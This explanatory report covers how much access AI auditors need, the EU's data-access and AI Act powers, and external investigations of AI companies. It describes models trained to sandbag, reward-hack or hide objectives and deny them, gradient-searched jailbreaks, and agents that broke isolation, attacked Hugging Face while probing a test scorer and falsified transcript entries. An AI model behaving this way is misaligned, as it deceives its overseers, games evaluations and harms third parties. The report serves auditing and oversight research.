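To judge whether X's algorithm had made users more hostile, a regulator should give more weight to Gauthier and colleagues, who tested the real algorithm and found no sign of this within seven weeks. Piccardi and colleagues tested demoting hostile posts, so their study would be more useful for deciding whether to require X to do so.

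## How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

The auditors of TikTok, Instacart and X needed little from the companies beyond ordinary accounts, because they were testing claims about what users saw. An auditor who wants to know whether a model has a hidden dangerous skill, or whether its developer knew about a fault, may need much more access.

### The dispute over black-box audits

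Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for an audit. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a hidden trigger. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't solve this, because its explanations often don't match how it produced those answers. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

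White-box access lets the auditor search for failures more systematically. The auditor picks an output the model should never give and calculates the gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would make that output more likely. Words can't change by small amounts, so with a language model the auditor uses the gradient to choose promising word swaps and then tries them. The resulting attacks often look like gibberish that no human tester would think to write. However, an auditor can sometimes find attacks without white-box access to the target by searching on open-weight models instead, which produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

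Activations can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Queries can show only that the auditor found no examples. If the auditor's classifiers couldn't tell from the chatbot's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering. The auditor would still have to show that a better classifier would also fail.

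Outside-the-box access, which includes access to training data and internal documents, helps auditors assess the developer as well as the model. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. A company's internal test results can show an auditor where to look, and its documents can show how the company responded to what it found.

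Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, rejected the argument on her blog, mathbabe, in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She agrees that black-box audits can't examine a system's components separately and offer little help with repairs, but she thinks neither matters. In her view, an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and engineers should find out why. An auditor who also sold repairs would have a reason to look for faults they could fix. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she doesn't mind how it reasons. She also denies that she has to guess at inputs. She gets as much historical data as she can from companies, sometimes with a regulator's help, and uses it to see how the system treated real people.

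Part of this dispute is about definitions. Casper and colleagues would count O'Neil's historical data as outside-the-box access. Her experience therefore supports the claim that auditors can often work without a model's weights, but not that queries alone are enough. Her approach is suited to detecting discrimination that has already affected many people, and is less useful for a model that nobody has used yet or a rare failure that hasn't happened.

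### Searching for planted faults

Researchers can test auditing methods with an auditing game, in which one team plants a fault in a model and others try to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the weights and training data succeeded and the team limited to an API failed. The result supports Casper and colleagues' argument, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference, and it comes from only four teams and one model.

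Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test with an AI agent as the auditor. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained it not to confess. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of discouraging confessions, which produced 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and counted as successful if any was right.

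With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many opening passages for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This can bring out information that a model hides when it answers as an assistant. White-box tools did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessions.

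These results only partly support black-box auditing. The best tool requires control over the raw text that reaches the model, which a public chat app doesn't give. On the hardest models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. The agent also used its tools badly. In two thirds of the runs where it had a simpler version of the text-completion tool, it never tried that tool. In another case, a white-box tool pointed to competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more skilled auditor might have learned more with the same access.

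A later survey of methods for studying models' internals, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), similarly cites a finding that activation oracles, models trained to describe another model's activations in words, gave auditing agents no clear gains. But tests on planted faults may not show how well such tools find real ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that the results depend strongly on how researchers trained the test model, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether they apply to behaviours that nobody planted.

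Some faults are hard to find even with white-box access. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute and other groups, gave a team five models to check for sandbagging, in which a model hides its true abilities during a test. Two of the models were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours of prompting and examining activations, the team identified one of them but missed the other, and wrongly classified the remaining three models as sandbagging.

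The sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, which defeated the black-box tests. Classifiers that read the activations did better, but other odd habits, such as using double negatives, caused false alarms. In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models, but it still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full abilities of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too. Fine-tuning was thus better at revealing what a model could do than at proving that it had been sandbagging. The study had one auditing team and ten models, including those in a practice game, which is too few for reliable error rates.

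Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tried to make fine-tuning better at telling hidden behaviour from newly learned behaviour. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour.
2. Fine-tune the model on them, but update only a small random share of the trainable parameters, usually between 3% and 25%.
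3. Score how strongly the model shows the behaviour on new prompts, and divide by its score after fine-tuning with all the trainable parameters.
4. Do the same with a model, or a behaviour, that is probably innocent.

If the suspect model's ratio is clearly higher, it probably had the behaviour already. One test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any. After training with 5% of the parameters, the ratio was 0.64 for that behaviour and zero for two behaviours that an earlier search had never got the model to show, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs. Nobody had planted the false claims, so this is some evidence that the method works on natural faults.

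The auditor needs to suspect the behaviour but doesn't need to know what triggers it. A company could offer the method through a modified fine-tuning service without handing over the weights. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

Auditors with access to training data can find behaviour that they would miss by only querying the model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to secretly favour one person. Fixed sets of black-box tests detected nothing unless the auditor knew who that person was, but a check of the training data found the examples that caused the behaviour.

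### Trading access for data

An auditor who can't get more access may be able to get more queries or computing power instead. Goyal and colleagues measured how far these can replace each other. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job, and varied three resources:

- *Access.* The probe first saw only the model's output, then also the score or probabilities behind it, then the hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.
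- *Data.* This was the number of queries, or of recorded conversations, for each model.
- *Computing power.* This was the number of parameters in the probe.

Researchers trained probes 64 times at each combination of access, data and computing power and tested them on new cases. They then drew contour lines through combinations that performed equally well. If a line joins a combination with little access and many queries to one with more access and fewer queries, an auditor can trade one for the other. Other kinds of probe might do better with the same resources, but the charts show only the run that scored best on the test data out of each 64, which makes the results look somewhat better than a typical run.

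**Fairness gaps**

The first task was to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. The probes estimated this gap for 1,650 small classifiers, using four to 100 queries per estimate. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

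Access helped little because the gap is in the outputs, which a black-box auditor can already see. The main difficulty is collecting enough outputs. If an auditor subtracts one group's approval rate from the other's, with 50 answers per group and rates near 50%, the standard error is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5/50), or 0.10. With 500 answers per group, it falls to about 0.03. This calculation needs almost no computing power, so the benefit of larger probes may have more to do with training probes than with fairness audits in general. The result supports O'Neil's view of discrimination audits.

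**Manipulated answers**

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose a similar input that led to the opposite prediction with about the same confidence, so the false answer looked plausible. Because a "yes" or "no" alone doesn't show which input produced it, probes that saw only the prediction did no better than guessing (AUROC of about 0.50), regardless of how many queries or parameters they had.

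Access mattered most here. On average across all amounts of data and computing power, access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing and the first layer added 0.05. The first layer probably helped because it is closest to the input and keeps details that later layers discard. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

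The developer in this test supplied genuine internal values from the substituted input. A more determined developer might fake these values too, although faking several layers consistently would be harder than changing one answer. Auditors without internal access may still be able to catch manipulation by comparing the answers they receive with those that ordinary users receive.

**Lies**

The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had a hidden instruction either to answer honestly or to deceive when a user asked whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and reply but not the instruction.

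| Conversations used | Access | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | No hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 | One hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | One hidden layer | 0.98 |

Thirty times as much data didn't quite make up for the missing layer. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 conversations, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

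The value of access also varied between models. With only the text of the replies, the AUROC was 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma. Mistral was an exception because more data could make up for a lack of access to hidden layers. An access rule that worked for one model could therefore require too much or too little access for another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were missing from their training data, such as falsely denying knowledge to a user with harmful aims. With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models gave a different answer under pressure from the one they gave in neutral conditions, the probes did no better than guessing on Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47). More training data often made the probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie. The probes may have partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction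 to lie, which would be absent when a model lied for another reason.

The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs and artificial data, so their exact figures shouldn't guide an audit of a commercial chatbot. The third used large models, but with probes trained only on lies that the models had been told to tell. Goyal and colleagues also didn't test access to weights, fine-tuning or training data, which are central to Casper and colleagues' case. Goyal and colleagues' finding that extra hidden layers add little therefore doesn't cover those kinds of access.

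### Matching access to the claim

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend giving auditors access in proportion to an audit's scope and the confidence it is meant to provide. They describe four levels of assurance but don't think the top two are feasible yet. Only the highest would let an auditor rule out material deception by the company.

The table applies the same principle to individual claims, using the evidence above and the sample-size calculations for the bank's chat assistant.

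| Claim | Least access needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The system can produce a particular harmful output | Black-box queries | One repeatable example proves it, but finding none proves little |
| The system treats two groups differently | Black-box queries or records of past decisions | Collecting enough comparable cases |
| Failures are rarer than a stated rate | Black-box queries that resemble ordinary use | Rare failures require thousands of trials |
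| A reply is a lie | One hidden layer and labelled examples | Probes may fail on unfamiliar kinds of lie |
| The reported answer came from the auditor's query | Internal values, or ordinary users' answers for comparison | The operator may fake internal values |
| The model lacks a dangerous skill | Fine-tuning | Failing to bring out a skill doesn't prove that it is absent |
| The model has no hidden objective | Weights and training data | No method tested here can rule one out |
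| The company knew about a fault | Internal test results, documents and staff | Records may be missing or incomplete |
| The company has not materially deceived the auditor | Deep access to its systems, records and staff | Brundage and colleagues consider this level of assurance out of reach for now |

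## Access that the law gives regulators and researchers

In October 2025, AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group in Berlin, requested figures on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stop at the AI-written summary above the links. Researchers can't get these figures from test searches, because the evidence is in Google's records of real users. The group made its request under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that requires the largest online services to open some of their records to regulators and researchers.

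The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had designated 28 such services by the end of August 2026, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

### The powers in the Digital Services Act

| Provision | Who can use it | What they can get |
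|---|---|---|
| Article 67 | The Commission | Documents and answers to questions |
| Article 69 | The Commission | Entry to premises, copies of records, and explanations of algorithms on the spot |
| Article 72 | The Commission | Access to databases and algorithms, with explanations |
| Article 40(1) and (3) | The Commission and the national regulator | Data for checking compliance, and an account of how the company designed and tested its algorithms |
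| Article 37 | Auditors whom the company hires | All relevant data and premises, at least once a year |
| Article 40(12) | Researchers, including those at non-profits | Data that anyone can see on the service |
| Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers | Non-public data |

The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide yearly turnover for giving false information or refusing an inspection, and up to 6% for breaking the act's main duties.

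The yearly audit gives an outsider the deepest regular access, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. Article 37 of the DSA is meant to limit this conflict of interest. The auditor can't have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The audit tests whether the company met its duties under the DSA, not whether its feed favours one party. Even compliance can be hard to establish. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) cites an analysis of TikTok's audit which found that the auditors could not verify whether TikTok had changed its systems during the period they were examining.

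### Public data and the fine against X

Researchers used to get public posts in bulk through free tools. X, then called Twitter, withdrew its free research access in 2023, and Meta closed its tool CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Article 40(12) made this kind of access a legal right.

According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), researchers seeking access must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and request only what they need to study a "systemic risk" in the EU. This broad category includes illegal content, discrimination, and harm to elections, public health or children. Researchers apply directly to the platform, so the platform decides whether its own critics get access.

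X approved 4.7% of requests, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, which *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes as the first non-compliance decision under the DSA. The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users, that its advertising archive was inadequate and that it obstructed researchers. Stravato Emes attributes €40 million of the fine to the obstruction of researchers.

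The Commission's reasoning became public in January 2026, when a committee of the US House of Representatives published the decision and called it proof of censorship. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) points out that the part of the decision on researchers' access covers only public posts, although the committee claimed that the Commission wanted X's internal data. X offered researchers access equivalent to a subscription that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month.

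The decision also settled several points that matter to auditors of other platforms. According to *Digital Services Act*, an article on the German news site Netzpolitik, the Commission treats a wait of more than two months as an illegal delay. It rejected X's attempts to limit access to researchers who paid, belonged to a particular kind of institution or were in the EU. X had also turned down applicants who could not prove that the data would be useful only for studying systemic risks, but researchers do not have to prove this.

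Researchers who meet the conditions may also scrape public data without asking first, and a platform can't use its terms of service to ban all scraping. This reduces the legal risk of scraping audits in the EU, though it doesn't cover the fake accounts that sock-puppet audits need. Scraping also lets researchers check the data a platform gives them. Stravato Emes cites findings that official research tools omit about half of the content on Instagram's Explore page and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's "For You" feed.

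X had 90 working days to fix its data access and advertising archive, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan for doing so (European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026)). X promised to screen applications faster, charge nothing and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping. It has six months to make the changes, which an outside auditor must then check. The Commission clarified several points before accepting the plan, which the national regulators' joint board had called insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. If X uses all six months, it will finish in January 2027, more than three years after the duty took effect.

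Researchers can sometimes get data faster by going to court. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, unlimited access to public data until the end of June so it could study the Hungarian election. The ruling confirmed that researchers can enforce Article 40(12) themselves and can sue in the country where they are based. The group had lost an earlier case about a German election because it waited too long to sue. German courts expect a request for urgent relief within one or two months, so a researcher who negotiates with a platform for longer than that may lose the chance to get it.

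### An application for non-public data

Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request records that they can't get by scraping. The auditors who tested TikTok with sock puppets could not rule out that it ranked videos by a private measure, such as how soon viewers swipe away. A vetted researcher studying a European election could ask for that measure. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), which sets out the procedure, gives examples of data researchers can request. They include what individual users saw and how they reacted, the data behind personalised recommendations, advertising prices, records of changes to moderation systems, and results of A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions of a feature on different users.

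An application goes through these stages:

1. *Portal.* The researcher consults the catalogue of data that each company must publish, then applies through the Commission's online portal. Catalogues needn't be complete, and a researcher may ask for data that the company left out. The application has to show that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interest in the project and can keep the data safe. It also has to explain why the project needs the data, and the researcher must promise to publish the results free of charge.

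2. *Regulator.* The researcher may apply to the national regulator at home or to the one in the country where the company has its EU base. The second of these always makes the decision. For most large platforms it is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. It has 80 working days, and can take longer if it gives reasons and a new date.

3. *Reasoned request.* If the regulator agrees, it sends the company a formal demand, called a reasoned request. This states what data the company must provide, how and by when. The regulator publishes a summary on the portal.

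4. *Delivery or objection.* The company either provides access by that date or asks for changes within 15 days. It has only two grounds for objecting. Either it doesn't have the data, or handing them over would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. The regulator decides within 15 days.

5. *Mediation.* A company that disagrees has five working days to ask for mediation, which the regulator can refuse. If both sides take part, they have 20 working days to choose a mediator and begin, and at most 40 more to reach agreement. The company pays. If they don't agree, the regulator's decision stands, although either side can go to court at any time.

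If every stage runs to its time limit, the process takes 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months, not counting public holidays, extensions and lawsuits.

The regulator may require an approved researcher to work in a secure processing environment, a protected computer system where the researcher can analyse the data but not take them away. The company must supply the documentation needed to understand the data, and it can't restrict the researcher's choice of standard analytical tools unless the reasoned request says so.

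### Results of the first year

The portal opened on 28 October 2025, and a team applied for TikTok data through the Dutch regulator the same day. The Irish regulator refused on 19 February 2026, close to the 80-day limit. According to the team's account, DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), the application failed five of the seven conditions, partly because it gave too little proof of the researchers' status, independence from commercial interests and data security. Two team members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so inexperience is not an obvious explanation. The regulator issued its guidance only in February 2026, according to the law firm Matheson, which was too late for first-day applicants.

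National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most asked for social media data, and the main topics included illegal content, advertising and AI features. Regulators had approved no applications by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report of a conference talk by the data-access specialist Katrin Weller. If that is right, no vetted researcher had received data almost a year after the portal opened.

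Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), however, write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate Google. They have probably mistaken an application for an approval, because AlgorithmWatch's own announcement describes only a request, and Weller's account is later.

The period of eighty working days from 19 May ended in the second week of September, allowing for a few holidays, so every application in that group should have had an answer or a notice of delay by the time of Weller's talk. A lack of approvals could mean that the applications were weak, that the regulators were slow or that the conditions are too strict. Publishing the number of refusals and the reasons for them would help to distinguish between these explanations.

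### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large online search engines, which have to meet the DSA's strictest duties. No AI chatbot had been on the list before. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI has four months to comply, so the duties apply from January 2027 (European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). They include assessing systemic risks, paying for a yearly outside audit and giving researchers access to data.

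The right to public data may not help much with ChatGPT. A researcher can collect millions of posts from X, but most conversations with a chatbot are private. Non-public data would be more useful. The Dutch data protection authority had to invent 1,500 voters because it couldn't see what ChatGPT told real ones. A vetted researcher could ask OpenAI how often ChatGPT recommended each party to Dutch users before an election, without seeing anyone's conversation. If the researcher applied on the first working day of January 2027 and the Irish regulator took its full 80 working days, OpenAI would receive the request in late April at the earliest.

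OpenAI could reply that the request goes too far. The designation rests on ChatGPT's ability to search the web, and many answers come from the model alone. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging service, which suggests that ChatGPT's chat function might fall outside the designation. However, the act also covers "related systems", and they think there is a case for counting the chat function as one. If the Commission disagrees, researchers could get records of voting advice that drew on a web search but not of advice that didn't, even though voters would have no reason to notice the difference.

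### The AI Act's powers over models

The EU's AI Act covers the model behind a service, regardless of who uses it or how many users it has. Its duties only partly overlap with those of the DSA, as the legal publisher Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* warns companies. Each of three articles adds to the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

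Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documents that a developer must keep, along with any other information it needs to check compliance. If the documents aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk from one of the most capable models, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can demand access through an API or by other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Under Article 93, it can tell the developer to comply with the act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

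Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines apply to refusing access or giving misleading answers as well as to breaking the underlying rules. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. If a developer put a model on the EU market before August 2025, it has until August 2027 to make that model comply.

Article 92 doesn't mention weights or fine-tuning, though an evaluator would learn more about a neural network from them than from source code. Its reference to other "appropriate technical means" looks broad enough to include both, but a developer could contest that. The act also has no equivalent of Article 40(4) of the DSA for general-purpose models. An independent researcher can take part in a compulsory evaluation only if the Commission appoints them.

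The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Under Article 54, a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside the EU before doing so. The representative keeps the technical documents, answers the Commission's questions and must resign if the developer breaks the rules. The DSA also requires foreign services to appoint a legal representative. The Commission can send its demands to these representatives, but a developer with no staff, assets or sales in the EU could still ignore a fine.

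Open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from the requirement for a representative unless they pose a systemic risk. The act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the number is six times the active parameters times the training tokens. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the model on which it built R1:

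6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is a third of the threshold, so the presumption wouldn't apply, although the Commission can designate a smaller model if it has comparable capabilities. The exemption does limited harm to auditors because they can test a downloaded copy. But withdrawing the model from the EU market wouldn't affect copies people had already downloaded.

### State laws in the United States

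American policymakers are still arguing about who should assess AI models and whether assessments should be compulsory. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. It warns that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend, and that there is little agreement on which risks matter most. A law that requires an audit without specifying what the auditor should test could therefore produce certificates that reassure people but have little value.

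California's SB 813, in its 2025 text, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers a defence if someone sued them for harm. The 2025 text of another Californian bill, AB 1405, would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency from January 2027. Neither text would have required developers to give auditors access.

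New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies mainly on disclosure. The largest developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Outsiders can compare a published plan with how the model behaves, but they will usually need another way to examine the model's internals or the company's records.

### Britain's regulator in court

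Britain's Online Safety Act gives the regulator, Ofcom, strong powers to demand information from companies. In February 2026, Ofcom used the act to demand detailed figures from Meta, TikTok and X on how they moderate harmful content. The companies challenged the demands in the High Court and lost, in one of the first tests of the act, according to The Indian Express' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against UK watchdog*. X called the demand the most burdensome it had received from any regulator. The judges said the companies had not adequately explained why it was so onerous, according to LBC's *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom*.

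The companies must now disclose how many users, including children, saw content that the companies later acted against, and how long appeals took. Sock puppet accounts could not collect these figures. The act also allows Ofcom to make a company test its algorithms while officials watch remotely. The most serious breaches carry fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

But the data go to Ofcom, which decides what to study and publish. Boutopoulou, who led a report on access for a publicly funded research body, wants independent researchers to have better access too. For example, she says outsiders can't properly evaluate new protections for teenagers on Meta's platforms without data on how teenagers use them.

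### Trade secrets, delay and small systems

Companies will probably object to many requests for non-public data on the grounds of trade secrecy. Under the European rules, commercial interests do not automatically justify refusing a request, but they can justify tighter conditions, such as keeping the data in a secure environment. These conditions let the first researcher do the work, but a second team that doubts the result would need its own approval to check it. We don't know how far regulators will accept such objections. Matheson reported in 2026 that the Irish regulator had not yet issued a reasoned request, so companies had not had one to object to.

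Delay can make an audit useless even when the researcher eventually wins. Stravato Emes notes that enforcement cases take one to three years, and by then the platform may no longer work as it did when researchers studied it. Auditors should therefore start collecting evidence from outside, through scraping or data donation, on the day they apply for official data. They can later use the official data to explain patterns they have already recorded.

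Many platforms are based in Ireland, so the Irish regulator's staffing matters to researchers across Europe. The regulator was still advertising for staff to work on vetted access after the portal had opened, with applications closing on 13 January 2026 (Coimisiún na Meán (2025)). One advertisement can't show that it was short of staff, but it had reason to expect demand, because 116 researchers had answered its survey about such access earlier in 2025 (Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*). Researchers who want to compare platforms add to the work because they must apply separately for each one.

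User thresholds leave out many of the systems in earlier examples. A bank's chat assistant or a reseller of model access is unlikely to have 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission can also end a service's designation if the service stays below the threshold for a year. Roblox reported 46.6 million users, less than 4% above the threshold.

The AI Act's powers over general-purpose models apply however many users a model has, but they don't extend to every product built on a model, such as a retailer's shopping agent with hidden instructions. The DSA would help only if the retailer's site had enough users to meet its threshold. Otherwise, an auditor who suspects such an agent has to test it from outside or ask the retailer for access.

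## Testing with and without the company's consent

An auditor with no legal right to a company's records can ask the company for access or test its product without permission. A company that grants access also sets the terms of the audit, while an auditor who tests without permission may lose their account or face a lawsuit.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI traced the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face to its own agents, it let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The third, from the safety group Redwood Research, worked for METR on contract. They published their findings and the terms of their access in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

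The two sides agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The inquiry would not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR had argued that a full investigation should look for causes in training, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

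The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' runs, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the researchers reported that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them a much broader set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

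They could not query the main model involved in the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so to check whether any transcripts were missing, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the run that had produced each one. They estimated from this that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

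The inquiry found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had communicated, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' written reasoning suggested that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and that they recognised the attack was outside their task. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently always as small experiments. Hugging Face's logs could show what the intruders did on its servers, but not their reasoning.

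To read all the transcripts in six days, each of the three researchers would have had to read about 72 a day, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR reports that the model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

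OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private report contained more than 100. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, apart from the cases noted in its report.

An unpaid auditor can still depend on a company. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. The researchers also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They acknowledge that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

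Goyal and colleagues describe this as the only external investigation of the intrusion. They add that the incident did not trigger California's reporting law for frontier developers, which covers only narrowly defined incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. The public learned what the agents had done largely because OpenAI chose to allow an outside investigation.

### Levels of assurance

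Two audits can both involve "deep access" and still justify very different amounts of confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which reflect how much an auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the audit involves | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on what the company provides, mainly about a particular system | A starting point for all frontier developers; the best current practice in January 2026 |
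| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions about the company's honesty | Not yet feasible; needs research and pilots |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out material deception | Not yet feasible; needs research and pilots |

The Hugging Face inquiry doesn't clearly belong to one level. It had access to raw transcripts, far more than most outside auditors see, but it covered a single incident and had to rely on what OpenAI said about the main model. An AAL-2 audit would also examine how the company makes safety decisions, protects its models and uses them internally.

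Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and want the findings to lapse when those conditions change, which could happen within days. METR and Redwood Research ran a separate pilot review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The review covered the system as it stood on 21 July 2026, but OpenAI was already expanding the system during the review, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

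Several of the paper's contributors worked for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, all of which later signed agreements to assess OpenAI. They know the practical problems well, but their organisations also stand to gain if auditing grows. The paper proposes an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit with government-approved standards that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

### Pledges and signed agreements

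On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with an ongoing presence and access inside an AI company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. He said evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

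On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
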